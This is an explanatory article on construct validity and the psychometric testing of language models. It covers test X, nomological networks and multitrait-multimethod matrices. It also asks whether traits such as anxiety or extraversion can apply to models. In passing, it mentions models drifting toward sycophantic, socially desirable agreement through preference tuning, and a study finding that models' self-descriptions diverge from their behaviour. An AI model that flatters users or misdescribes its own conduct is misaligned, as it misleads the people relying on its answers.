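# Construct validity when the test subject is a language model

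## Constructs, tests and language models as test-takers

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of something that cannot be observed directly. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of people, where testers have to show that a questionnaire score measures anxiety or reasoning ability, for example. In the 2020s, researchers began giving the same questionnaires and puzzles to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and publishing scores for the models' personality, moral attitudes and reasoning ability.

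The names of these scores affect what people expect of a model. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, points out that people who read that a language model can "reason" understand the word as they would if it described a colleague. They generalise broadly about what the model will do and assume it has related abilities. If the score only reflects skill at one sort of puzzle, those expectations will be wrong.

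### The vocabulary of testing

The unobserved attribute is called the construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the first article to set out the idea at length, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". A person either has or lacks some constructs (the article's example is amnesia) and has others to some degree (cheerfulness). Both kinds of construct imply that people who have the attribute will probably act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation.

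A test consists of items, each a single question, statement or task. An item might be the statement "I am the life of the party", rated from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or a number sequence to continue. A scoring rule turns each answer into a number, and the score is the sum or average of these numbers.

Answers to different items are usually correlated. For example, people who agree that they are the life of the party tend to agree with other statements about sociability. A statistician can account for this by assuming that one unobserved quantity, called a latent variable, underlies all of those answers. A latent variable is a term in a statistical model, while a construct is a term in a psychological theory, so it takes an argument to show that one corresponds to the other. Cronbach and Meehl warned that anyone who treats such quantities as real dimensions of personality takes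 on a substantial burden of proof.

Reliability is the consistency of scores across repetitions, equivalent wordings and items of the same test. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, gives the example of a thermometer that reads 98.6°F, then 103.2°F, then 95.1°F on the same healthy person. Such a thermometer can't be used to diagnose a fever. But consistency alone isn't enough. A clinical thermometer in boiling water shows its maximum reading every time, because its scale stops at about 107°F, and we learn very little about the water from that reading.

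The *Assessment Glossary* of the American National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a specific interpretation of test scores for a given use. A test is therefore valid only for particular interpretations and uses. For Cronbach and Meehl, researchers validate a principle for drawing inferences from scores, and the same questionnaire may support one inference but not another.

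An interpretation of test scores can fail because the test leaves out part of the construct, which psychologists call construct underrepresentation. For example, an anxiety test that asks only about a racing heart and sweaty hands omits worry. It can also fail because scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, which is called construct-irrelevant variance. A science exam written in needlessly difficult prose has this problem because it partly measures reading ability.

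### Why psychologists needed construct validity

Psychological tests spread quickly through American schools, hospitals and businesses after the Second World War, and people with little training often used them. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what developers should investigate before publishing a test. The committee distinguished four types of validation.

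Predictive validation compares test scores with a later outcome. For example, scores on a test of manipulating wooden blocks may predict something an employer cares about, even though the employer has no interest in the skill itself. Concurrent validation compares test scores with another measure taken at about the same time, as when a school checks whether a multiple-choice spelling test can replace dictation. In content validation, the developer defines a domain of possible items and shows that the test samples it systematically.

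All of these need a standard that everyone accepts, either an outcome (the "criterion") or a domain of content. Much of what clinical psychologists wanted to measure had no such standard. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a researcher who uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion to test whether counting the dots in a test figure is a sign of "compulsive rigidity". One patient never counts dots, yet the psychiatrist rates him as rigid. Asked why, the psychiatrist recalls that the patient, otherwise easy-going, leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Straightening blotters is no better a sample of rigidity than counting dots, so the psychiatrist's rating is also a fallible measure.

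Construct validation, the fourth type, was meant for cases like this one. Meehl and a colleague, R. C. Challman, first formulated it while considering how the committee's recommendations would apply to projective techniques such as the Rorschach inkblot test. The full committee then revised it. The 1955 article was Cronbach and Meehl's own elaboration, and they said the committee would probably not have agreed on all of it. Professional standards have since gone further in the same direction. As Lin recounts, they treat validity as a single argument about what a score means, drawing on evidence about content, predictions and much else.

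### Test X

Cronbach and Meehl show how the reasoning works with an invented test and invented results. Suppose that students take a test called X. An experimenter tells them that they have failed a Psychology I exam and measures how much their palms sweat. Scores on X correlate .50 with the sweating. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variation in one variable that goes with variation in the other, so .50 corresponds to a quarter.)

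X predicts sweating moderately well, and that prediction needs no interpretation. Interpretation becomes necessary once somebody proposes that X measures anxiety proneness, because X might instead measure academic aspiration. Ambitious students have more to lose from a failed exam, so they would sweat more too. The .50 correlation is consistent with both interpretations, and only further evidence can distinguish them.

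| Further result | If X measures anxiety proneness | If X measures academic aspiration |
|---|---|---|
| X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of the student's tenseness | Expected | No clear reason to expect it |
| X correlates .55 with loss of intellectual efficiency under painful electric shock | Expected | No clear reason to expect it |
| X correlates .68 with the Taylor Anxiety scale, an existing questionnaire | Expected | No clear reason to expect it |
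| Average scores fall from patients with an anxiety state, to reactive depression, to "normal", to psychopathic personality | Expected | No clear reason to expect it |
| X has negligible correlations with social class, vocational aim and value-orientation | Expected | Surprising, since ambition should go with at least some of these |

The last row is the strongest evidence against the rival interpretation, that the test measures academic ambition. A measure of academic ambition should be related to what students want to become or what they value. This test is related to neither, so Cronbach and Meehl consider it fairly safe to drop the idea. The shock result is also evidence against it, because no grade is at stake when someone is trying to think while in pain.

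A less useful result in the example is that palm sweating under threat of failing psychology also correlates .60 with sweating under threat of failing mathematics. This suggests that the reaction is not specific to one course, but it does little to help us choose between the interpretations, because an ambitious student would presumably dread both failures. An economic threat would be a better test. Cronbach and Meehl mention one but invent no result for it.

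They conclude that we can be fairly confident that X measures anxiety proneness if the current theory of anxiety can accommodate the positive correlations and predicts no correlation where none was found. Without a theory of anxiety, the correlations in the table can't show what X measures.

### Three layers

The argument about test X depends on three things that are easy to run together.

A conceptual definition states in words what a construct is, what falls under it and what kind of subject can have it. Cronbach and Meehl don't give one for "anxiety proneness", the construct in their test X example, but something like "a person's lasting tendency to react to threats of many kinds with tension and bodily arousal" would fit their results.

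A nomological network is a set of lawlike relations that tie a construct to other constructs and to things we can observe. For example, anxiety-prone people sweat when they hear bad news, seem tense to their friends and think less well under shock, and they are equally common in every social class.

The remaining layer is the measured variables. An operational definition is the exact procedure that turns the construct into a number. For X, this procedure consists of the items, the instructions and the scoring. The other variables also need procedures, which specify where to measure the sweat, what form the fraternity brothers fill in and how strong the shock should be.

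A problem in one layer can look like a problem in another. If the fraternity brothers received a confusing rating form, the .45 correlation might disappear even though X and the theory of anxiety were both sound. If "anxiety proneness" meant only nervousness about exams, the correlation with performance under electric shock would be puzzling rather than supporting evidence.

### How a language model takes a test

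A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each token (a word, part of a word or symbol) that could come next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, turn such a program into a chatbot. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in documents such as books, news articles, computer code and web forum conversations. In post-training, the developers use dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant to adjust the model's parameters so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful, accurate and thoughtful. When someone types a question, the model generates the Assistant's next turn in the dialogue.

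A researcher gives a language model a questionnaire by putting each item into a prompt, the text that the model receives. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) built their prompts from several parts. One prompt contains a short self-description by someone who loves mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter, with an instruction to give answers that match it. The prompt then includes the statement "I value cooperation over competition", which the model has to rate by how accurately it "describes you", from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate").

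Researchers usually obtain the answer in one of two ways. The first is to let the model write it, with the program drawing tokens according to their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives nearly the same answer each time. At higher settings the answer may change from run to run. The second way is to look directly at the probabilities of the response options ("1", "2" and so on) as continuations of the prompt. Serapio-García and colleagues ranked the options by these probabilities.

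They also presented every item separately, so that no answer could affect the next. In a continuous conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of the text it continues. Lin argues that consistency across items may then come from the model's tendency to continue a conversation coherently rather than from a trait.

Ability tests work in much the same way. Machine-learning researchers call them benchmarks, and Freiesleben notes that their parts correspond closely to those of a psychological test. An item might ask for the next number in 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The answer 21 counts as an error of 0 and any other answer as an error of 1. The model's score is its average error over all items.

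A less familiar difficulty is deciding what counts as the test-taker. Test X had to be given to many students because a correlation requires subjects who differ from one another. One model answering one prompt gives only one score, which isn't enough to compute a correlation. Serapio-García and colleagues addressed this by combining 50 short biographies with varied instructions and response scales, which gave 1,250 sets of answers per model. They used the same combinations for every test, so they could match scores across tests. They concluded that personality measurements were reliable and valid for some of their 18 models under specific prompts, with stronger evidence for larger models and those tuned to follow instructions.

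A language model can be tested with a persona, meaning a described person it is told to answer as, or without one, as the default model. Correlations across 1,250 sets of answers, each given in the character of one of 50 described people, show how systematically a model portrays such people, but a further inference is needed to draw conclusions about the default model. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) therefore treats each model as one individual, as do most researchers who apply such tests. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gives every model the same instructions and the items in their original order, in Chinese and in English, and repeats the whole battery in independent runs. These repeated runs measure how reproducible the answers are, but Lin warns that treating 1,000 outputs from one model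 as 1,000 independent participants makes the results look far more precise than they are.

Marks and colleagues propose that even the default Assistant is best understood as a character, which the model assembles from the people and fictional figures in its training text and which post-training then refines. They are unsure how complete this account is, but it explains some odd behaviour. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A model that describes itself as having a body may just as readily agree that it worries about the future.

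Developers often tune models by rewarding the responses that human raters prefer. According to Lin, this can push a model towards agreement and socially desirable answers, regardless of the item's content. Small changes to the prompt can also affect answers. Lin describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg in which relabelling the options in moral dilemmas from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent preferences.

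Suppose someone gave test X to a language model. The Taylor scale would be easy to give to the model too, since it is a list of statements. Users could perhaps stand in for the fraternity brothers and rate the model's replies as tense or calm. But palm sweating can't be measured in a model, and there is no obvious counterpart to a painful shock. Most of the remaining evidence would compare text with text, and the model has learned from much writing in which anxious people describe themselves. Its answers to two anxiety questionnaires might agree just because the same phrases tend to occur together in that writing.

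In Lin's view, a scale that is valid for humans is not necessarily valid for a model that gives plausible answers to it, because the score could mean something different for a different kind of respondent. If all the evidence for a test is about people, further evidence would be needed to show that its score means the same thing for a model.

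## What a construct means, and what that meaning assumes about the subject

Researchers have to say what a score means for a person before they can check whether it means the same thing for a language model. They often skip this step. MacKenzie, Podsakoff and Podsakoff (2011), in *Construct Measurement and Validation Procedures in MIS and Behavioral Research*, criticise researchers who assume that naming a construct defines it.

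### What a definition has to contain

In their guide for researchers in management information systems (the "MIS" of the title) and the behavioural sciences, they say that a construct's definition should specify the type of property and the entity that can have it. The property may be a thought, a feeling, a perception, an action, an outcome or an intrinsic characteristic. Job satisfaction, for example, is a feeling that belongs to a person, while "IT capability" is a set of competencies that belongs to a firm. Leaving out the entity can confuse a whole field. Researchers studying workplace "climate" disagreed about whether it belongs to an organisation or to an individual. They resolved this by separating two constructs, a unit's shared climate and each employee's psychological climate.

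A definition also needs to state the attributes that make something an instance of the construct. MacKenzie and colleagues use the example of a submarine described as a steel boat that can float, can operate on or below the surface and has an underwater escape trunk. Only the ability to operate on or below the surface is both necessary and sufficient. Floating is necessary but not sufficient, because a ferry can float too. An escape trunk is sufficient but not necessary, because a submarine might not have one. Being made of steel is neither necessary nor sufficient.

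The attributes in a construct's definition determine what the construct covers. If commitment to an organisation means only "a positive feeling about one's organisation", then loyalty also counts as commitment. If workplace deviance is defined as stealing from the company, harassing a coworker and drinking on the job, it is unclear whether calling in sick when healthy also counts. The definition should also specify how stable the construct is, since a personality trait lasts for years and a mood may pass in an hour. It should describe the construct itself, not only its causes or effects.

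Some constructs have no necessary attributes. MacKenzie and colleagues cite the political scientist Gary Goertz, who argues that some concepts work by family resemblance, where any one of several attributes is enough for a case to qualify. The same three researchers later wrote *Recommendations for Creating Better Concept Definitions* (2016), which covers concepts with and without necessary attributes and ends with questions that authors and reviewers can ask about a definition.

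Psychologists have usually taken for granted what kind of entity a construct applies to. Cronbach and Meehl called a construct an attribute "of people", but this is weak evidence that only people can have such attributes. They were writing about tests that only people took, and the same article treats hunger in an animal as a construct. Excluding language models would require a reason based on what the particular construct means.

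### The concept, the attribute and the score

The word "construct" has several senses, and people who use different ones can misunderstand each other. In one sense a construct is a concept, which a textbook passage quoted by MacKenzie and colleagues describes as something that scientists put together "from their own imaginations". Cronbach and Meehl use the word for the attribute that the concept refers to, such as a particular student's anxiety proneness. Researchers also use a construct's name for the measured variable, as when someone reports that "anxiety fell by four points".

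The dispute over whether a language model has the construct of anxiety is about whether it has the attribute, anxiety itself. A language model has learned the concept well enough to explain it and to write convincing anxious characters, and it gets a score when it fills in a questionnaire. We can't tell from either fact whether it has the attribute.

MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) distinguished intervening variables, which only summarise observed relations, from hypothetical constructs, which refer to unobserved things or processes that are supposed to exist. Electrical resistance is an intervening variable. Saying that a wire has a resistance of 2 ohms means that 6 volts will drive 3 amperes through it, 10 volts will drive 5, and so on. If the measurements hold up, there is no further question about whether the resistance exists. An electron is a hypothetical construct. Physicists suppose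 that electrons exist, and they could be wrong even if every measurement supporting that supposition were correct.

Similarly, if a gas consists of small colliding particles, then with some simplifying assumptions we can derive the law that pressure times volume stays constant at a fixed temperature, but we can't derive the particles from the law. The observed law is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the particle theory to be true, whereas it is both necessary and sufficient for a claim about an intervening variable.

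MacCorquodale and Meehl counted "anxiety", as several learning theorists of their time used the word, among the hypothetical constructs. In that sense, a person's high anxiety score implies that something is going on inside them which their answers alone don't establish. For a language model, "anxiety score" could have the same implication, or it could just be shorthand for "gives high ratings to these statements under these prompts".

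### One name for two things, two names for one thing

In psychology, the jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. Cronbach and Meehl give an example without using the term. One psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean openly assaulting others, while another also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness may persuade the first that it does not.

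Lin cites a finding by Elyoseph and colleagues that ChatGPT reached expert-level scores on the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale. Lin thinks the scale may measure how well a model describes emotions in words rather than whether it is aware of any. The two are harder to separate in people, because a person who describes feelings in detail has usually had some.

Research on models also has a jingle problem, because "the personality of a model" can mean the way it answers by default or the range of characters it can play. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing of models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers must say which they are measuring. They cite work by Han and colleagues suggesting that a model expresses its default values and its instructed values through partly different internal components. If so, a single personality score could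 mix two things that need separate evidence.

The opposite mistake, the jangle fallacy, is to assume that two things differ because their names do. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology's *Read My Lips No New Constructs* (2025) warns about "construct proliferation", in which researchers introduce supposedly unique constructs that duplicate existing ones. A construct counts as new only if, among other things, its definition sets it apart from those already in use.

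Two similar terms in Lin's review do meet that condition. Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with the user's beliefs, while acquiescence is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. A model that endorses both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert" shows acquiescence, even if the user has expressed no opinion.

### The argument against transfer

Some critics of model testing think that using the word "anxiety" for both people and models is a jingle fallacy. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

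1. The meaning of "anxiety" requires certain features in the subject, such as a body that threats affect or a self that lasts.
2. Language models lack these features, or nobody has shown that they have them.
3. Therefore no score can measure anxiety in a language model.

Lin makes a version of this argument about a model that endorses "I worry about the future". Lin writes that human anxiety presupposes temporal experience, a persistent self and embodied consequences of threat, and that nobody has shown that current language models have these. A similar argument about extraversion would start from social life, since extraverts seek out company and enjoy it.

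If language models lack something that anxiety requires, no score can measure their anxiety. But if we don't know whether they lack it, that conclusion is too strong, and we can say only that interpreting the score as anxiety isn't yet justified. Lin's wording supports this weaker conclusion.

### Meaning or mechanism?

The claim about meaning needs more scrutiny than it usually gets. A feature that all anxious people share might be part of what anxiety is, or only part of how humans become anxious and show it.

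On at least one definition of hunger, the feature clearly belongs to the meaning. Cronbach and Meehl describe a theorist who thinks of hunger as a tissue need and won't accept "time since feeding" as equivalent, because it leaves out how much energy the animal has used. The argument against transfer works for hunger defined this way, because something without tissue can't be hungry in this sense, even if it writes that it is.

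Anxiety is less clear. Sweaty palms helped to validate Cronbach and Meehl's test X because the theory predicted them as an effect of anxiety. A musician who takes a beta blocker before a concert may have steady hands and a slow pulse but still dread going on stage. This suggests that a definition of anxiety could leave out bodily arousal.

"Embodied consequences of threat" can also mean that something bad could happen to the subject. This meaning is much harder to remove from the definition, because a threat has to be a threat to somebody or something. If nothing bad can happen to a subject, it's hard to see what it would be anxious about. It's an open question whether being shut down or retrained is bad for a language model in the relevant way, and that can't be settled with a questionnaire.

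Whether anxiety requires a lasting self depends on the kind of anxiety. A passing state of anxiety only requires a subject that lasts as long as the state does. Proneness to anxiety requires something that carries a disposition over time, but the subject doesn't have to remember its past, since a person with severe amnesia can still be prone to anxiety. A language model's parameters stay the same between conversations until the developers change them, so they could carry a stable disposition even if the model has no record of earlier conversations.

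Temporal experience also covers more than one requirement. Worry is about things that haven't happened yet, so a worrier must be able to represent the future in some way. A definition of anxiety may or may not also require the worrier to experience time passing.

A language model can be talkative and keep a conversation lively, but if extraversion is defined to require enjoying this, talkativeness alone doesn't show that the model is extraverted. A test item about parties also assumes that the subject has been to parties. This is a problem with the item, because someone who has never been to one could still be an extravert.

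Conscientiousness seems to assume the least about the subject. It could be defined as careful, organised and persistent work, without requiring self-discipline, the ability to keep working when one would rather stop. Some people find order and persistence easy, and we still call them conscientious, so self-discipline looks like one way of becoming conscientious. The definition could therefore apply to a model even if it has no wish to stop.

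The argument against transfer is therefore strongest when the definition names feelings or bodily needs and weakest when it names ways of acting.

What a construct means also depends on how its parts combine. MacKenzie and colleagues describe some constructs whose parts add up and others whose parts multiply. Job performance is additive if good work on one's main tasks can make up for being unhelpful to colleagues. The credibility of a source is multiplicative, because a source that completely lacks either expertise or trustworthiness has no credibility.

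Suppose we rated worry and bodily arousal from 0 to 1, and a subject had 0.8 for worry and 0 for arousal. The subject's anxiety would be 0.8 out of a possible 2 if we added the ratings, but 0 if we multiplied them. The argument against transfer depends on something like multiplication, where the absence of any required feature makes the total zero. If anxiety is a family resemblance concept, the absence of one feature is even weaker evidence that the subject lacks anxiety, though the subject would still need some of the others.

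Psychologists can't look up which structure is correct. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "we do not yet know precisely what anxiety is", and thought we would be able to say only once we knew all the laws that involve it. The claim that anxiety requires a body therefore relies on a definition that later research could revise.

The claim that language models lack bodies, social lives and experience is easier to accept for some of these than for others. A program that only reads and writes text has no body in the ordinary sense. Whether it has a social life depends partly on the definition, because it exchanges messages with a great many people but often only when they write to it. The model's own statements are poor evidence about whether it has experiences, since it may write about "our bodies" as readily as about its worries.

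### Four ways to respond

Researchers testing models can keep a construct's human definition, reduce the definition to the construct's role, redefine the construct as a pattern of responses, or stop using the word. Lin suggests the role-based versions of anxiety and conscientiousness in the table below. The role-based version of extraversion and all the replacement names are invented examples.

| Response | Anxiety | Extraversion | Conscientiousness |
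|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the human definition | Tendency to react to threats with worry, tension and bodily arousal | Tendency to seek company and enjoy it | Tendency to be organised, careful and persistent |
| Reduce it to a role | Hedging, negative language and hesitation, with no bodily response to threat | Drawing the user into longer and livelier conversation | Systematic answers that keep to a goal, with no self-discipline involved |
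| Redefine it as a response pattern | Consistently high ratings of statements about worrying | Consistently high ratings of statements about sociability | Consistently high ratings of statements about order and diligence |
| Drop the word | "Rate of hedging and negative words" | "Questions asked per conversation" | "Share of instructions carried out" |

If researchers keep the human definition, a valid score would mean what readers expect, and readers could use findings about anxious people to form expectations about the model. But researchers must first show that the model can have the attribute at all. Until then, even a low score is uninformative. MacKenzie and colleagues observe that denying one thing doesn't affirm another. By that reasoning, if a model can't be anxious, a score of zero for anxiety doesn't show that it is calm, just as a stone's lack of anxiety doesn't make it calm.

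Lin prefers to look for what the review calls computational analogs, which keep a construct's theoretical role but have a different mechanism. Researchers could then study what makes a model hedge or lose track of its goal without first deciding whether it has feelings. But a reader could no longer infer that a model with a high score is distressed, or that it is "more anxious" than a person with a lower score on a human questionnaire.

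But Lin's examples don't yet specify the whole role of anxiety. Hedging, negative language and hesitation are outputs, and a careful letter about a bad diagnosis may contain many hedges and negative words even if its author isn't anxious. The role of anxiety in people also includes what triggers it and how it affects other abilities. An analog would have to increase when the model faces something like a threat, and perhaps also interfere with its reasoning, as electric shock did for the students who took test X. Lin raises the open question of what evidence would show that an analog preserves explanatory structure and is more than a new label for regularities in text.

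Ye and colleagues define a construct in a language model as a "synthetic behavioral manifestation", a systematic pattern of responses that psychometric methods can measure. They explicitly don't assume that models have subjective experience. They define it this way because developers need to measure and control how chatbots behave towards users, whatever the chatbots are like inside. Researchers can therefore start measuring without first settling whether models have inner states, but a reader can't infer from an anxiety score that the model worries about anything.

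Whether a test score supports inferences about a model's other behaviour depends on how much behaviour the construct covers. If "extraversion" means only the ratings that a model gives to ten statements, the score can hardly be wrong, but we can't use it to predict how the model will chat. Defining extraversion as a pattern across questionnaires and ordinary conversations lets us make that prediction, which could turn out to be wrong.

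Cronbach and Meehl allowed for constructs that only summarise behaviour, but pointed out that these can still be mistaken. They imagined a psychologist who finds that tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities correlate, and who concludes that intelligence is the manipulation of words. The psychologist then has to revise that conclusion when a block-design test with instructions given in mime correlates with them too.

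Another risk is that a summary gradually turns into a hypothetical construct. MacCorquodale and Meehl describe how this happened to libido in psychoanalysis. The word could start as a harmless general name for sexual needs, but psychoanalysts later wrote of libido flowing, becoming dammed up and turning into anxiety, as though it were a fluid. MacCorquodale and Meehl objected that the nervous system contains no pipes for such a fluid, and that a hypothetical construct should be compatible with what is known about the underlying system.

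Something similar could happen with the traits of language models. Ye and colleagues themselves write about values that a model learned in training and about its "inherent characteristics", as distinct from its ability to act out a persona. Such values and characteristics may well exist, and the internal differences that Han and colleagues report are some evidence for them. But the claim that they exist goes beyond the definition of a construct as a response pattern, so a questionnaire score alone can't support it.

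Dropping the word would prevent most of these misunderstandings. Readers won't feel sorry for a model because it has a high "rate of hedging and negative words." Lin and Ye et al. both describe a step in this direction, the Core Sentiment Inventory that Ma et al. built for models. It measures a model's positive or negative leanings using thousands of neutral words, without asking the model to describe itself. Readers can't apply research on human traits to such a score without first showing that the measure is related to those traits.

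New construct names can also multiply quickly. Ye and colleagues report that two research groups developing value systems specifically for language models arrived at different structures, and two groups looking for models' basic abilities identified different sets. Ye and colleagues suggest that the new constructs may depend on the tools, tasks and models each group used. SIOP's warning applies here too: a new label is useful only if its definition distinguishes it from existing constructs.

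Researchers may need to treat different constructs differently. Conscientiousness keeps most of its meaning when they define it as a way of working, so they can reasonably use the word for models if they check how the models actually carry out tasks. Extraversion loses the enjoyment of company, so a narrower term such as "talkativeness" would be less misleading. Anxiety loses the most, because without dread or anything at stake for the subject, only a style of writing remains. A different name would be better until someone shows that this style also serves some of the functions that anxiety serves in people.

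## Defining a construct by its relations to other constructs

To say what functions anxiety serves in people, we have to say what sets it off, what it interferes with and which other traits go with it. Cronbach and Meehl treated relations like these as the definition of a construct. In their view, saying what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs, and they called this system of laws a nomological network.

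### The laws in a network

Some laws in a network connect two observable things. In the test X example, students who sweated over one exam also tended to sweat over the other. Other laws connect a construct to something observable, such as a law that anxiety-prone people tend to score high on a certain questionnaire. The rest connect constructs to one another, such as a law that anxiety-prone people tend to have low self-esteem. Any of these laws can be statistical, so a few anxiety-prone people with high self-esteem wouldn't refute the last one.

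Researchers can test a law relating two constructs only indirectly, using the laws that tie each construct to a measurement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that anxiety correlates −.50 with self-esteem, an anxiety questionnaire correlates .70 with anxiety, and a self-esteem questionnaire correlates .80 with self-esteem. If nothing else affects the correlation between the two questionnaires, their scores should correlate .70 × −.50 × .80 = −.28. An observed correlation near −.28 supports these assumptions as a set. A correlation of zero would mean that at least one of them is wrong, but it wouldn't show which.

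Cronbach and Meehl say that a network defines each construct implicitly, by its place in the network. They illustrate this with the "psychopathic deviate" scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Its developers derived the scale from hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Later researchers found high scores among professional actors, nurses whose supervisors judged them unafraid of mental patients, and hunters who had carelessly shot someone. It's hard to find a short description of behaviour that covers all these people, but according to Cronbach and Meehl, any clinician who knew the test would have guessed each result. The clinicians had a rough theory of what such people are like, and that theory gave the construct its meaning.

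A construct is scientifically admissible only if some laws in its network involve observables, though the construct itself may be many steps of derivation away from them. A new construct or law can be added to the network only if it generates predictions that observation confirms, or reduces the number of laws needed to make the existing predictions.

Two very different procedures can measure the same thing if the network ties them to the same construct. People first judged temperature by touch. The mercury thermometer agreed with touch well enough for people to take it seriously, and it gave more regular results, such as nearly constant melting points. The kinetic theory later explained why mercury expands with heat. Physicists measure the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in a laboratory in completely different ways, but they regard the two as one quantity because the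 same body of theory connects both measurements to it. Cronbach and Meehl point out that our confidence in this depends on how much evidence supports the relevant parts of the theory.

A test of anxiety in a language model could therefore use a measure other than sweat, but it would need a well-supported theory connecting that measure to the same construct. Psychology has no theory of anxiety in models comparable to the one physics has for temperature.

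### A multitrait-multimethod matrix

Two procedures can also agree for reasons unrelated to the construct. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that every score reflects both a trait and the method of measuring it. To separate the two, researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and correlate all the scores with one another.

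The matrix below uses invented numbers for a study in which several hundred people rate their own calmness (the opposite of anxiety), sociability and diligence on a questionnaire, and their friends rate them on the same traits. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Calm (self) | Sociable (self) | Diligent (self) | Calm (friends) | Sociable (friends) | Diligent (friends) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
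| Calm (self) | (.88) | | | | | |
| Sociable (self) | .50 | (.86) | | | | |
| Diligent (self) | .38 | .33 | (.85) | | | |
| Calm (friends) | **.45** | .18 | .13 | (.80) | | |
| Sociable (friends) | .20 | **.52** | .08 | .32 | (.82) | |
| Diligent (friends) | .12 | .09 | **.40** | .24 | .20 | (.78) |

The bold figures are correlations between two methods of measuring the same trait. They are well above zero, which is convergent evidence.

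Each bold figure should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods. For calmness, .45 is higher than .20, .12, .18 and .13. This holds for all three traits, which is discriminant evidence. The pattern of relations between traits should also be the same throughout the matrix, and it is. Calmness and sociability are always the most closely related pair, and sociability and diligence the least.

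A harder requirement is that two methods of measuring the same trait should correlate more strongly than measures of two different traits that use the same method. Sociability and diligence meet this requirement, but calmness does not. People's ratings of their own calmness correlate .50 with their ratings of their own sociability, but only .45 with their friends' ratings of their calmness.

The failure suggests a shared-method effect. Calmness and sociability correlate only about .20 when one rating comes from the person and the other from friends, so some of the .50 correlation probably comes from the questionnaire. For example, people who want to make a good impression may describe themselves as both calm and sociable. A researcher with only the questionnaire would have overestimated how closely the traits are related.

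Real matrices often look worse than this one. Campbell and Fiske found an example in a 1937 study of drives in laboratory animals. Hunger and thirst measured with an activity wheel correlated .87, but hunger measured with the wheel correlated only .48 with hunger measured in an obstruction box. *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* (Schimmack, 2021) gives a similar example from ratings of children's attention problems. Teachers' ratings of how well a child listens correlated .70 with their own ratings of how organised the child is, but only .45 with mothers' ratings of listening and .44 with fathers'. A further analysis, which separated what the raters shared from what was specific to each, estimated a correlation of .99 between listening and being organised, so the ratings gave no grounds for treating the two as distinct symptoms.

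Correlations can sometimes put rough limits on how much of a test's variance reflects the construct. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity, defined as something independent of knowledge. If the test correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least .40² = 16% of its reliable variance is irrelevant. If it also correlates .60 with success at an inventive laboratory problem, perhaps 36% or more is relevant. Creativity would then account for between 36% and 84% of the reliable variance. The lower limit is tentative, because the test and the laboratory problem might share something other than creativity.

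Serapio-García and colleagues built multitrait-multimethod matrices for language models, using two personality questionnaires as the two methods. For each trait, they required the correlation between the questionnaires to exceed that trait's correlations with other traits by more than .40 on average. Campbell and Fiske describe agreement between maximally similar methods as reliability, and agreement between maximally different methods as validity. Both questionnaires ask for ratings of self-descriptions, which makes them similar methods, so their agreement is closer to evidence of reliability.

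*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) goes further by comparing questionnaire scores with behaviour. Judges rated 2,500 replies that the 25 models wrote to behavioural prompts. Some judges were language models, which never rated models from their own provider. Because language-model judges may share biases with the models they rate, the main standard was human ratings of 300 of the replies. As the title indicates, the models' self-descriptions differed from their behaviour.

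### Borsboom's objections

Campbell and Fiske designed their matrix for a field with little theory. Defining a construct by its relations requires much more theory, and Borsboom objects in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* that psychologists don't have it. Physicists can write their theories as systems of equations, but what psychologists call a nomological network is usually what Borsboom calls "nomological sketchwork", a set of vague connections between loosely defined ideas.

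A network of relations can define a construct only if nothing else fits the same place in it. Suppose we define intelligence as whatever is positively related to general knowledge and negatively related to criminal behaviour. Years of schooling would probably fit too, but schooling isn't intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl conceded that psychological networks are incomplete, and that this makes the constructs in them vague. Borsboom thinks the consequence is worse, because too many different constructs fit the same description.

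Borsboom also objects that a network gives a term meaning without giving it reference. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have different meanings, but both refer to the planet Venus. If a construct is only a position in a network, a test could be valid because its correlations match the theory, even if nothing in the test-taker corresponds to the construct. Borsboom can't see how a test could measure people's attitude to nuclear energy if attitudes didn't exist. He proposes that for a test to be valid, the attribute it measures must exist and cause differences in the scores.

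Schimmack thinks the network idea is sound but that few psychologists have followed it. On this view, psychologists should write a network as a structural equation model, a set of equations for how strongly each construct affects the scores and the other constructs. They could then fit the equations to data and correct them. This would deal with the vagueness, though different constructs might still fit the same equations. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* recommends giving up the idea that theories are networks of laws and judging theories by how well they explain things.

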